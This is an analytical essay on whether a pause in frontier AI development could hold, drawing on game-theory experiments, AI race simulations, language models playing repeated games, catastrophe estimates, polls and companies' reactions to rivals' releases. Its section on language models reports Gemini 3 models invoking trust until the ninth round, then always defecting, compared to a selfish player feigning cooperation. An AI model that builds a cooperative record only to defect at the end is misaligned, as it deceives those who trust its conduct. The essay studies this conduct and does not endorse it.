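- **Group decisions.** Kagel and McGee (2016) compared individuals with teams of two who discussed each move. The teams defected earlier and cooperation unravelled faster, though it never disappeared. Governments and companies also decide in groups.
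- **Known records.** Cox and colleagues (2015) showed players how their partner had behaved in an earlier experiment, and cooperation rose.
- **Long experience.** Mao and colleagues (2017) had 94 people play up to 400 ten-round matches over twenty weekdays. Cooperation mostly stabilised by the end of the first week, because about 40% of the players never defected first even when this cost them a good deal.

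A government would go through a pause only once, so the behaviour of beginners may be a better guide than that of people who have played 30 matches. In the three earlier experiments with ten-round matches, between 36% and 61% of players cooperated in the first round of their first match. But a government has months to think about each move and advisers who know the theory.

The small stakes are a bigger limitation. In the easy version, a student who defected on a cooperator gained 12 points, or about four or five cents. The payoffs were also the same in every round, so none of these experiments tests what people do when the temptation to defect grows as the end approaches.

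### Games with an uncertain end

The parties to a pause would probably not know which round was the last. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data on 2,415 people from 15 papers, mostly about prisoner's dilemmas that had a fixed chance of ending after each round. From these data they estimated how often people would cooperate in the first round of one particular game:

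| Chance of ending after each round | First match | Seventh match | Fifteenth match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89.5% | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 50% | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| 10.5% | 62% | 69% | 81% |

Experienced players behave much as the grim-trigger condition predicts, cooperating far less when the game will probably end soon. This drop in cooperation is only about 14 percentage points for beginners, compared with 61 for players in their fifteenth match. If leaders resemble beginners, a nearer end would damage a pause less than the theory suggests, but an agreement with a long future could also get less cooperation than the theory predicts.

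Dal Bó and Fréchette also find that people often fail to cooperate even when the game is long enough for cooperation to be an equilibrium. Cooperation rates are high only when cooperating is still worthwhile for a player who seriously doubts that its partner will cooperate. A pause agreement that only just satisfied the grim-trigger condition would therefore be unlikely to hold.

### Choosing between two equilibria

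Theory doesn't predict which of a stag hunt's two equilibria the players will reach. Cooper, DeJong and colleagues tested this in *Communication in Coordination Games* (1992). Each player chose between an option worth 800 points whatever the other player did and one worth 1,000 points if both chose it and nothing otherwise. The second option is better only for a player who is more than 80% sure that the other will choose it too.

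When the players couldn't communicate, nearly all pairs ended up with the safe payoff of 800. When one player could make a non-binding announcement of its intention beforehand, about half reached the better outcome, and when both could, about nine in ten did. In a pause, racing corresponds to the safe option, because it protects a party against being left behind. If the parties are in a stag hunt, even public statements of intent might help a lot, although a lie would harm a government's rival far more than it harmed a student.

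Larger groups find it harder to coordinate. In a 1990 experiment by Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, groups of 14 to 16 people chose how much effort to make, and everyone's earnings depended on the lowest effort in the group. Everyone would have earned the most if all had chosen the highest level. Within ten rounds, most people in these groups were choosing the lowest level, whereas most pairs who kept the same partner reached the highest. This fits the earlier calculation that each extra company able to spoil a pause makes the pause harder to keep.

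### An AI race for money

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, made the race itself the experiment. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, of whom 340 finished. Each person represented a company competing with one other for technological supremacy. The rules were as follows:

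- In every round, both players choose safe or unsafe development at the same time. Safe development moves a player forward 1 step and unsafe development 1.5 steps.
- If both choose safe, each earns 1 point. If both choose unsafe, each earns 2. If they differ, the unsafe player earns 2.4 and the safe one 0.6.
- The race lasts at least five rounds. From the fifth on, it has a 20% chance of ending after each round, which gives an average of nine.
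- The player who has gone further wins 100 points, worth £2. If they are level, they split the prize.
- A winner may suffer a setback and lose everything it earned in the race. The chance of this is the share of its choices that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk. The maximum was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A loser faces no risk of a setback.

After each round, players could see each other's choices, progress and accumulated risk.

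A single round of this game is what game theorists call a deadlock, not a prisoner's dilemma. In both games, each player does better by choosing unsafe development, whatever the other does. But here two unsafe players also earn more than two safe ones (2 points each instead of 1), so the best choice for each player is also best for the pair.

The risk of a setback changes this over the whole race. Two players who are always safe can expect 59 points each, from half the prize and nine rounds at 1 point. Two who are always unsafe would get 68 each if they avoided a setback, but their expected payoff falls below 59 once the maximum risk is above about 13%. Both players would then be better off if both were safe, even though unsafe development still earns more points in every round.

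If each player had to make one choice for the whole race, the payoffs would be:

| Maximum risk | T (unsafe against safe) | R (both safe) | P (both unsafe) | S (safe against unsafe) | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109.4 | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock |
| 60% | 48.6 | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Stag hunt |
| 90% | 12.2 | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Stag hunt |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma only if the maximum risk is between about 13% and 51%, and none of the groups played in that range. But players could change course every round, which makes unconditional safety easy to exploit. Against a rival who is always safe, a player who chooses unsafe once and safe afterwards wins by half a step. That player can expect about 100 points even at a maximum risk of 90%, because a single unsafe round adds little risk. Safe development can therefore last only among players who would respond to an unsafe move.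 A pause agreement with a winner-take-all prize has the same weakness, since a very small violation could be enough to win.

The results supported neither of the researchers' main preregistered predictions. People chose unsafe development about 56% of the time whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%. Their appetite for risk, measured in a separate gambling task, did not predict their choices either. They chose unsafe development more often, 64% of the time, when the maximum risk was 10%, but the researchers added that group later.

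The paper's title comes from an analysis the researchers had not planned. After a round in which both players chose safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of choosing unsafe by about a third. This effect is barely significant in one version (p = 0.048) and not significant in another that leaves out the player's first move (p = 0.113). It also seems to disappear when the player's own last choice was unsafe. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that falling behind makes people reckless.

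There is better evidence that players respond to their rival's last move. In the same analysis, a player's odds of choosing the unsafe option nearly doubled if the rival had just chosen it, although the effect narrowly missed significance in the preregistered model (p = 0.057). Players in other repeated games also copy their rivals. Copying could help sustain a pause, because parties would copy each other's restraint, but one violation, or a false report of one, could start a race.

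At a maximum risk of 90%, two players who were always unsafe could expect 6.8 points each instead of 59, yet people still chose unsafe more than half the time. This is only limited evidence that competitors will race to their own ruin, because the difference was worth only about £1 and people who sign up for paid online studies are used to small sums. A setback also hurt only the winner, whereas a loss of control over AI would hurt others too. The chance of the race ending stayed constant from the fifth round on, so the results can't show whether people take more risks as they approach a finish line.

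### Role-playing exercises

Simulation games are more realistic than experiments but less controlled. In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the future of AI, teams play governments and technology companies and decide what to research, hide and negotiate. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of the people who ran 43 of these games over four years.

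International agreements, and challenges to them, recurred across the games. Races made the situation less stable, and good outcomes nearly always required cooperation between players who had strong reasons to compete. Cybersecurity was often critical because a lead is worth little if a rival can steal it. Unexpected crises could also change the course of a game. The paper describes patterns that the facilitators noticed but doesn't measure how often players cooperated or how long their agreements lasted, so it can't show whether agreements failed more often as powerful AI came closer.

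People who volunteer for a simulation game about AI probably take its dangers more seriously than the average official does, which could make them more willing to cooperate. But they might race more readily than they would in real life, because losing control of an imaginary AI has no real consequences and makes the game exciting. The designers also have a large influence on the results. They decide how dangerous racing is and how easily players can detect cheating, so a game in which races usually end badly partly reflects what they believe.

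The AI Futures Project held about 25 tabletop exercises that helped it develop *AI 2027* (2025), its scenario of a race between the United States and China. The exercises can help people drafting a pause agreement see how it might fail, but not how likely it is to fail.

### Language models as players

Researchers can make language models play the same games thousands of times at little cost. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, including a ten-round prisoner's dilemma whose instructions stated the number of rounds. Overall cooperation rates in prisoner's dilemmas ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

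Their behaviour in the last round of the ten-round cooperation games differed even more clearly:

| Model | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99–100% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | Below 3% | Below 3% |

According to Affonso, people typically cooperate between 10% and 20% of the time in the last round, so Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated far more than people do. It may have treated cooperation as worthwhile in itself, or it may not have applied backward induction. Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, still cooperated more than half the time in the ninth round and then always defected in the tenth. The Gemini 3 models often mentioned trust and reputation in their written reasoning until the ninth round, then switched to strategy and defection in the last. This resembles the reputation model of Kreps and colleagues, in which a selfish player imitates a cooperative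 one as long as doing so benefits it. Likewise, a party's good record early in a pause agreement may reveal little about what it will do at the end.

Newer models were not consistently more or less cooperative than older ones, so a result for one model is a poor guide to how its successor will behave. Among OpenAI's smaller models, cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% over successive generations, while among Google's it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%.

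Abstract games may not reveal how models would handle a real dispute over AI. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,535 one-shot scenarios, written with the help of a language model and based on a catalogue of AI risks. In one of them, a defence minister must choose between limiting autonomous weapons and speeding up their development while a rival makes the same choice. Across 15 models, the share of choices that served both parties best was 47% in prisoner's dilemmas, 57% in stag hunts and 77% in games of chicken.

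Cooperation rates again varied widely between models. Claude 4.5 Opus cooperated in 98% of the prisoner's dilemmas and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast in 2%. Google's Gemini 3 Flash responded to the incentives much as theory predicts, cooperating in 18% of the prisoner's dilemmas and 85% of the stag hunts. GPT-5.2 instead cooperated more often in the prisoner's dilemmas (59%) than in the stag hunts (31%).

The two studies also got different results for GPT-5 Nano. It almost never cooperated in Affonso's abstract games, but did so in 49% of the prisoner's dilemmas that Cobben and colleagues wrote as realistic situations. The number of rounds can't easily explain this difference, since repetition should make cooperation more attractive. The wording of the problem probably matters a great deal.

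Experiments with language models are weak evidence about human leaders. A language model has no country to lose and no voters to face, and its training data includes a lot of text about the prisoner's dilemma. The results would matter more directly if governments or companies began to rely on such models for strategic advice. Two governments with the same interests could then receive opposite recommendations because they had bought different models or described the situation differently. The models also made better choices when Cobben and colleagues added measures to encourage cooperation. Socially beneficial outcomes improved by up to 31%, and mediation worked best.

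## What leaders, experts and the public believe about the stakes

Unlike the players in the experiments, who knew the payoffs researchers had set, companies and governments have to estimate theirs. Which game they think they are in depends on how likely they consider a catastrophe, how much they expect the winner to gain and how soon they expect AI to reach the self-improvement threshold.

### The chance of catastrophe

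Some heads of AI companies put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from AI at 10% or higher. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) lists Elon Musk of xAI at about 20% and Dario Amodei of Anthropic at 10–25%. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said 10–20% in August 2026, but told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs, thinks AI doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Sam Altman of OpenAI says he doesn't know how anyone could make such an estimate.

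These people's estimates cover different outcomes. Scribner notes that some mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. The time span also changes as people repeat the numbers. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, put the chance of extinction above 10% within the next decade. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changed this to "this decade", which shortened the period from ten years to about four.

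Surveys of experts cover more people but have similar problems. Roussel and colleagues report that in the largest, a 2023 survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, between 38% and 51.4% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, depending on the question. The researchers answered well before AI agents broke into other companies' systems in summer 2026. Scribner also charts a newer survey by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, in which 272 experts estimated the chance of catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030 if companies carry on as they are. They gave a 21.5% chance of such harm from dangerous AI capabilities and 12.8% from false information, so "catastrophic" here clearly covers much more than extinction.

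Amodei now resists giving a single number for the chance of something going wrong. He told CNN that it is "very low" on the right path and could be higher than Hubinger's figure on the wrong one, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI*. Separate estimates for each path are more useful for a pause agreement than an overall estimate, because a party deciding whether to cheat needs to know the risk if it races.

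### Whether the winner takes all

American leaders often say that the United States must win the AI race. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) quotes President Trump saying the country is "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". His predecessor, Joe Biden, stressed keeping the technology from adversaries who might use it for cyberattacks or military purposes. Only Trump's statement comes close to a winner-take-all belief, and even "dominance" needn't mean an advantage that no rival could undo.

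Company heads have cited the rivalry as a reason not to slow down. In 2023 Altman told the Atlantic that people in liberal democracies should cheer on OpenAI rather than "authoritarian governments", and Brad Smith of Microsoft argued that slowing down would let China race ahead (Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*).

Chinese statements are harder to interpret. In a speech, Xi Jinping has mentioned the risk of losing control of AI. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026), a report from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, says the two powers "should work together" on developing and governing AI. A government could endorse that sentence because it feared a catastrophe, feared losing the race or hoped to slow down whichever country was ahead.

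People can take a company's plans, perhaps misleadingly, as evidence of what a rival state would do. In late 2025 Eddie Wu, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, announced a roadmap towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, used this announcement to argue that a unilateral moratorium would give China an enormous advantage.

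The American public is less committed to winning. In Pew's June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, 43% called US leadership in AI extremely or very important, and 22% called it not too important or not at all important. More thought China was ahead (36%) than thought the United States was (12%). A 2024 poll of 1,040 people for the AI Policy Institute, which advocates caution, came closer to asking about winner-take-all stakes. According to TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition*, 23% wanted to build powerful AI as fast as possible to gain a decisive advantage over China, while half preferred to use America's lead to stop any country from building powerful AI.

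### Which game the stated beliefs imply

Asked about a 10% chance of extinction, Altman said that companies must not take that risk, "whether it's 10 or eight or six" (Prothom Alo's *OpenAI's Altman won't do IPO this year, calls AI extinction risk “unacceptable”* (2026)). Taken literally, this means that winning does not justify even a 6% risk. By the switching-point formula, q = W / (W + D), his remarks then imply that extinction is at least about 15.7 times as bad as winning is good.

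Suppose a company has these values and also accepts 10%, the bottom of Amodei's range, as the risk from racing. With the worked model's other assumptions, the payoffs are:

| Risk from racing | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.67 | 0 | −1.57 | −2.47 | Stag hunt |
| 1% | 0.83 | 0 | −0.16 | −1.15 | Prisoner's dilemma |

At a 10% risk, the company would keep to a pause if it were at least 57% sure that its rival would too. But those two beliefs come from different people. Altman says OpenAI has not taken a 10% risk and would not, according to Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat*. If he thought OpenAI's safeguards kept its own risk to 1%, the same values would give a prisoner's dilemma, as the second row shows. A developer can therefore sincerely call extinction risk intolerable and still be tempted to cheat, because it trusts itself more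 than it trusts others.

The result also depends on how bad a catastrophe Amodei's 10–25% estimate refers to. If the average catastrophe he has in mind is only three times as bad as winning is good, the switching point is 25%, and a party with an estimate in his range but below 25% would be in a prisoner's dilemma.

### How near the threshold looks

The companies' leaders think self-improvement is close. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said in September 2026 that internal results gave him a "strong expectation" that the current pace could continue into recursive self-improvement, Business Standard reports. Altman described a "larval version" of it in 2025, and Musk says it is under way.

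Amodei thinks AI progress sped up around the summer of 2026, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He warned that within six to twelve months, AI without sufficient safeguards could direct swarms of agents able to take control of large parts of the internet. He also thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches "critical levels" could substantially reduce the risk if developers used the time to improve alignment (making AI systems act as people intend). If he is right about both the timing and the value of a delay, a pause would have to begin very soon to gain that time.

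By contrast, few Americans in a survey for the Future of Life Institute (2025) thought expert-level AI would quickly lead to superhuman AI. So most of the public support for slowing down comes from people who don't expect a sudden, decisive advantage, and they might withdraw it if they came to expect one.

### What the public wants

In a 2023 YouGov poll, 72% of American voters wanted slower AI development and 8% wanted it faster, according to Vox. Later polls found similar views, though their questions differ too much to show a trend. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) and the Future of Life Institute's survey measured support for a pause, while an AP-NORC poll, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), measured opinions of the current speed.

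Other pollsters asked people to weigh caution against competition, including Fox News, in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, and Change Research, in results reported in Swartz's (2026) *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. Reuters/Ipsos asked both kinds of question, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

| Poll | Date and sample | Question | Result |
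|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight | July–August 2025, 1,509 adults | Temporary pause until stronger regulations are in place | 67% for, 16% against |
| Future of Life Institute | Published October 2025, US adults | Immediate pause until safety is proven | Just under two-thirds for |
| Fox News | December 2025, 1,001 voters | Careful approach, or rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |
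| Change Research (Swartz) | April 2026, 2,702 voters | Stricter rules, even if the lead might go to China | Majority for |
| Reuters/Ipsos (The Straits Times) | September 2026, 1,277 adults | Is slowing down good or bad? | 55% good, 13% bad |
| Reuters/Ipsos (The Straits Times) | Same poll | Safe development, or staying ahead of the world | 73% safe, 23% ahead |
| AP-NORC (Los Angeles Times) | Published October 2026, US adults | Speed of development | 64% too fast, 8% too slow |

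None of these questions is about a slowdown that China would join. The questions about competition are a harder test, because they measure whether people would accept caution even if rivals pressed on. For someone who would pause even then, the game is harmony. I doubt most respondents would go that far, because stricter rules are a much smaller sacrifice than a pause, and losing "the lead" sounds much milder than permanent defeat.

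CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports on a September survey of 2,051 adults. Most wanted to slow AI down without stopping it, but most also thought the United States must develop it faster than China. Both are possible only if China slows down more than the United States does, and Chinese citizens could reasonably want the opposite.

An older poll by America's New Majority Project suggests that this support might be fragile. After respondents considered the threat of China leading the world in AI, the share who preferred policies for developing AI as quickly as possible rose 14 points to 33%. The poll also found that 74% didn't trust China's Communist Party to comply with an international limit on AI. In a stag hunt, that distrust alone could defeat an agreement that both countries wanted.

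### Who says they would slow down if others did

Altman has come closest to promising a slowdown. He told Fortune that he would be willing to make a decision "extremely against" his investors' financial interest, and that he expects the heads of the leading companies to meet about common safety measures. Oreskovic (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*, reports that he suggested a coordinated plan might come soon. But the slowdown he has in mind is modest. He wrote that development should not stop, but "it should be slower than it otherwise could be" (The New Indian Express' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*). A rival could hardly check such a promise, since nobody knows how fast OpenAI would otherwise have gone.

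Amodei's plan starts with outside evaluators at individual companies, moves to common standards among American companies, and ends with international agreements that might include a "speed limit" on self-improvement. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wants an industry standards body that could eventually coordinate a slowdown, and Musk has endorsed Amodei's call. Business Standard reports that Amodei saw little sense in slowing down in 2023, when models were much weaker. His willingness to slow down has grown as the threshold has come closer, the opposite of what the report's main claim predicts.

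Trump opposes slowing down because China would gain an advantage. That objection applies to a unilateral pause, and a joint pause with good inspections could in principle address it. But a joint pause wouldn't give him dominance, so he might still prefer to keep developing AI while China has stopped.

### Why the statements are weak evidence

A stated willingness to pause, like a bare promise not to abuse a decisive advantage, is weak evidence of what a party will do. A party that intends to race also gains if its rival pauses, so it has reason to claim the same willingness. In the worked stag hunt at a 20% risk, its payoff is −1 if the rival pauses and −1.8 if the rival doesn't.

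Companies also have shares to sell. Altman cited safety when he ruled out a stock market listing in 2026, but Prothom Alo notes that OpenAI was already considering a delay in June, when shares in Musk's SpaceX were tumbling after its own listing. Anthropic went ahead with its listing plans while Amodei called for restraint. Warnings could help a company by making its product sound powerful, or hurt it by frightening customers and inviting regulation. Critics disagree about which way the companies are biased. Lennard (2026) argues in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that talk of doom draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over the danger, accused it and OpenAI of downplaying the power of what they are building. His warning is more credible than most because he gave up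 his job to make it, but it isn't evidence of what the people still in charge believe.

Governments have their own reasons to misstate their beliefs. As in the game of chicken, a government that admits it is frightened may encourage a bolder rival to race. A government may also claim it will race regardless only to bargain for better terms.

Even when governments state their views sincerely, neither can be sure what the other believes. Suppose a government puts the risk at 20% and so needs to be at least 44% sure that its rival will pause before it will pause itself. It thinks the rival's leaders are equally likely to share its estimate or to put the risk at 5%, in which case they will race whatever happens. If it is 80% sure that leaders who shared its estimate would pause, it is only 40% sure overall that the rival will pause, so it races. The rival's leaders may share its estimate and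 race for the same reason.

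## How companies and governments react to a rival's breakthrough

A rival's new model can quickly change how a company assesses the race. The company might then release its own models sooner, spend more, or test less for safety, and it may do any of these without the others. To judge whether the rival caused these changes, we also need to know what the company was already planning, because a frontier model takes longer than a few weeks to build.

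### ChatGPT, November 2022

ChatGPT showed that a chatbot could answer questions well enough to threaten Google's search business. Google already had a comparable chatbot, LaMDA, which it had offered to a small number of people, Deccan Herald reported. So Google mainly learned that a small competitor was willing to release a chatbot to everybody and that the public wanted one.

In December 2022 Google's leaders declared a "code red". Managers moved staff from research and from Trust and Safety to help build AI products, according to 9to5Google. By January the company planned to unveil more than 20 products during 2023, and in March it opened its chatbot Bard to the public. Some of this work had begun before ChatGPT appeared, since executives reviewed plans for several of the products less than two weeks after its release.

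The evidence that Google lowered its safety standards is stronger. Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) draws on internal documents and interviews with 18 current and former workers. It describes a December meeting at which Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, discussed the scores products needed before release. Child safety still required 100%, but 80% or 85% might be enough for fairness. People familiar with the matter said that in March she overruled her own team's finding that Bard could cause harm and was not ready. Gennai replied that she had added to the team's list of risks and passed it to senior leaders, who approved a limited experimental launch.

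ChatGPT probably sped up a decline in Google's ethics work that had already begun. The company had pushed out both leaders of its ethical AI team by February 2021, and most product reviews were voluntary. The episode fits the weak evidence from Fernández Domingos and Han that players who fall behind take more risks.

I know of no good evidence that ChatGPT made Google spend more overall in the first months after its release. Google's parent company, Alphabet, was cutting about 12,000 jobs at the time, including at least three on the responsible AI team.

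### DeepSeek-R1, January 2025

R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, according to Axios' *Altman calls DeepSeek's R1 "impressive" and promises better models* (2025), and DeepSeek said R1 cost far less to train. Investors had assumed that better AI would need ever more computing power. Technology shares lost about $1 trillion in value, including $600 billion from the chipmaker Nvidia (TweakTown's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman responds to DeepSeek AI hype*).

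The Hill's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model ‘impressive’* reports that Altman wrote OpenAI would "pull up some releases". BGR guessed he meant the o3 models, which OpenAI had already unveiled. Altman also said the company would continue with its existing research plans, so although he publicly promised faster releases, his statement is not evidence that OpenAI's research sped up.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given testers six months with GPT-4 but only days with o3. According to TechBriefly (2025), testers had needed two months to find some of GPT-4's worrying capabilities, so a test lasting days could easily miss similar ones. OpenAI responded that automation had made testing more efficient and that the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

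It is much less clear that R1 was the reason for the shorter tests. TechBriefly names DeepSeek as a source of the pressure, but The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, which summarises the same report, names Meta, Google and xAI. General competition explains the change at least as well as R1 does.

The American government's first response was mild. Trump called R1 both "a wakeup call for our industries" and a "positive development". Amodei went further in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, arguing that R1 made limits on selling chips to China "even more existentially important than they were a week ago". He had been calling for stronger limits a few weeks earlier, so R1 gave him a new argument for an existing position. None of these statements establishes that R1 changed what the government did.

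### Did DeepSeek-R1 raise spending?

Spending plans allow a better test, because there are figures from before and after. The four largest American spenders are Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. Their combined capital spending, much of it on data centres, developed as follows:

| Year | Combined spending | Growth on the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About $224 billion | 63% |
| 2025, forecast in February 2025 | $302 billion | 35% |
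| 2025, actual | $359 billion | About 60% |
| 2026, planned in February 2026 | About $650 billion | About 81% |

The 63% figure comes from The Irish Times' *Big Tech lines up over $300bn in AI spending for 2025* (2025), the forecast comes from UBS, and the last two totals come from Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026). UBS's forecast implies the 2024 total, and the sources may count spending slightly differently.

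Spending grew at about the same rate in the year after R1 as in the year before. The individual companies' announcements also show little sign of a reaction. Microsoft and Meta published their plans in January (GDN Online's *Tech megacaps plan to spend more than $300bn in 2025*), which left almost no time to revise them. Amazon planned to spend more than $100 billion, up from about $83 billion, but its chief executive had predicted an increase the previous October, as Siegler notes. Alphabet's $75 billion plan looks most like a response, since it was almost 30% above market expectations. However, those were outsiders' expectations, and Alphabet announced the figure about a week after the market fell, which is rarely enough time for a company to draw up a budget of that size.

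R1 could still have affected spending. If good models had become cheap to train, companies had a reason to spend less, but fear of a closer rival may have offset it. The question at the time was whether the four companies would cut back, and TechCentral's *DeepSeek fails to deter $325-billion gamble of the century* (2025) reported that they definitely would not. The figures rule out a cutback, but they don't show that R1 started a new spending race.

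### Gemini 3, November 2025

OpenAI declared a code red three years after Google did, a reversal that Goldman (2025) noted at the time. On 18 November, Google had released Gemini 3, which beat OpenAI's best model on several measures. Gemini's monthly users had already risen from 450 million in July to 650 million in October, according to PPC Land.

About two weeks after the release, Altman told staff to focus on ChatGPT and delay other projects, including advertising. Fortune (2025) quotes him on competition: "You just don't let any competitor get oxygen." OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December and a new image model five days later.

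TechRadar's *OpenAI races Gemini 3 to the top with GPT‑5.2 drop this week* reported that OpenAI had moved up GPT-5.2's release from later in December. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that the code red had helped but wasn't why the model came out that week. *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025) reported that the company had been building the model for many months and that outside testers had used it for several weeks. The model therefore probably existed before the code red. If both accounts are roughly right, Gemini 3 moved the release by a few weeks at most.

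The evidence on safety testing is thin. Some employees reportedly asked for a delay to improve the model (*OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo*), but they may have wanted to make it more useful rather than safer. Simo said OpenAI had followed its safety protocols. The code red is also not evidence of higher total spending, because it moved people and computing power within the company.

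A "code red" at OpenAI is less desperate than it sounds. Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, said it had declared several of them to make staff focus on one goal (Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025)). Altman also seems to have overestimated the threat from Gemini 3. Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT* reports that the model had done less damage than he feared and that OpenAI expected to end the code red in January.

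### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The model had found thousands of major vulnerabilities in operating systems, web browsers and other software, and Anthropic let only selected organisations use it, for defensive work. In this case, the breakthrough led to caution from the company that made it rather than from its rivals.

A week after Anthropic's Mythos appeared, OpenAI responded with GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of an existing model adapted for cyber defence (Reuters' *OpenAI GPT-5.4-Cyber Joins Anthropic Mythos in AI Cybersecurity Space* (2026)). The response was probably less rushed than it looks, because OpenAI had already begun preparing for controlled access. Willison (2026) noticed that GPT-5.4-Cyber extended a scheme OpenAI had launched in February, under which users prove their identity to get fewer restrictions on cybersecurity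 work.

The practice of restricting access to new models then spread unevenly. In June Anthropic released Mythos 5 and a public version, Fable 5, which doesn't answer questions about security, biology or chemistry (*Behold Mythos!*). Fable 5 also refuses requests related to distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, so some of its safeguards protect Anthropic's lead as well as the public. The Trump administration raised concerns about both models. OpenAI met much less resistance when it updated its cyber model to a similar level later that month, according to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026). OpenAI first released its next family of models, GPT-5.6, to users chosen by the American government (*GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*). In the autumn Google initially limited Gemini 4 Carbon to a group of cyber defenders while it tested safeguards (The Free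 Press Journal's *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, Claims Strong Cybersecurity Benchmarks*).

Companies' behavior between 2023 and 2026 counts somewhat against the claim that restraint gets harder as the prize gets closer. Google lowered its standards in 2023 to release a chatbot whose main fault was bad advice, whereas in 2026 companies held back models that could break into other people's software. But a company that restricts access gives up some revenue while keeping the model for its own research, so it can be cautious about release without slowing down at all. The clearest halt of 2026 came in August, when OpenAI restricted work on Astra because it was worried about its own model, not because of a rival's breakthrough.

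### Reaction or coincidence?

Frontier companies now release models so often that almost any breakthrough will seem to provoke a response. GPT-5.2, for example, arrived less than a month after GPT-5.1. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists eight models from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba and OpenAI between 9 and 18 November, and says that OpenAI "answered" its rivals on the 17th. With that many launches, one company's will follow another's within days even if neither is reacting to the other.

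The famous episodes are also a biased sample, because journalists write about breakthroughs that alarm rivals and ignore those that rivals dismiss. A fair test would compare each company's internal release dates, budgets and testing schedules before and after every major launch by a rival, but no such record is public. There is good evidence that rivals' successes change priorities and sometimes release dates, decent evidence that competition in general reduces testing, and very little evidence that any one breakthrough raised total spending.

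### What a surprise reveals

Suppose a government believes its rival is twelve months behind, and then the rival releases an AI model that shows the gap is only six. In most race models, a smaller gap makes both sides try harder. The government has also learned that its estimate can be off by six months, so the rival might already have caught up, or have something better it hasn't released. Hidden progress makes a pacing agreement more tempting to break, as the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* showed, and a surprise makes that danger seem more real to everyone.

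DeepSeek's R1 shocked investors, but Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, thought it fitted the existing trend (McKay, in *Anthropic’s CEO Defends U.S. Export Controls, Calls DeepSeek’s Advances “Expected”*) and put DeepSeek close to American models seven to ten months older (Kowatek's *Anthropic’s CEO says DeepSeek shows US export rules are working*). As the head of a competitor and a supporter of export controls, he had an interest in saying so. Share prices don't reliably measure the capability gap either. In September 2026 DeepSeek offered a slimmed-down model at such a steep discount that shares in Alibaba and other Chinese rivals plunged (The Straits Times' *DeepSeek pushes out ‘faster, leaner’ updated AI model*). Investors may have been worried about profits rather than capability.

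### If an agreement is in force

A surprise can undermine a pause even when nobody has cheated. In Gan's example, a follower six months behind needs twelve months to catch up, and the agreement is worth its monitoring costs only while the catch-up time is above 6.9 months. If a new model showed that the follower had been only three months behind all along, and nothing else changed, the catch-up time would be six months and the agreement would no longer be worth keeping.

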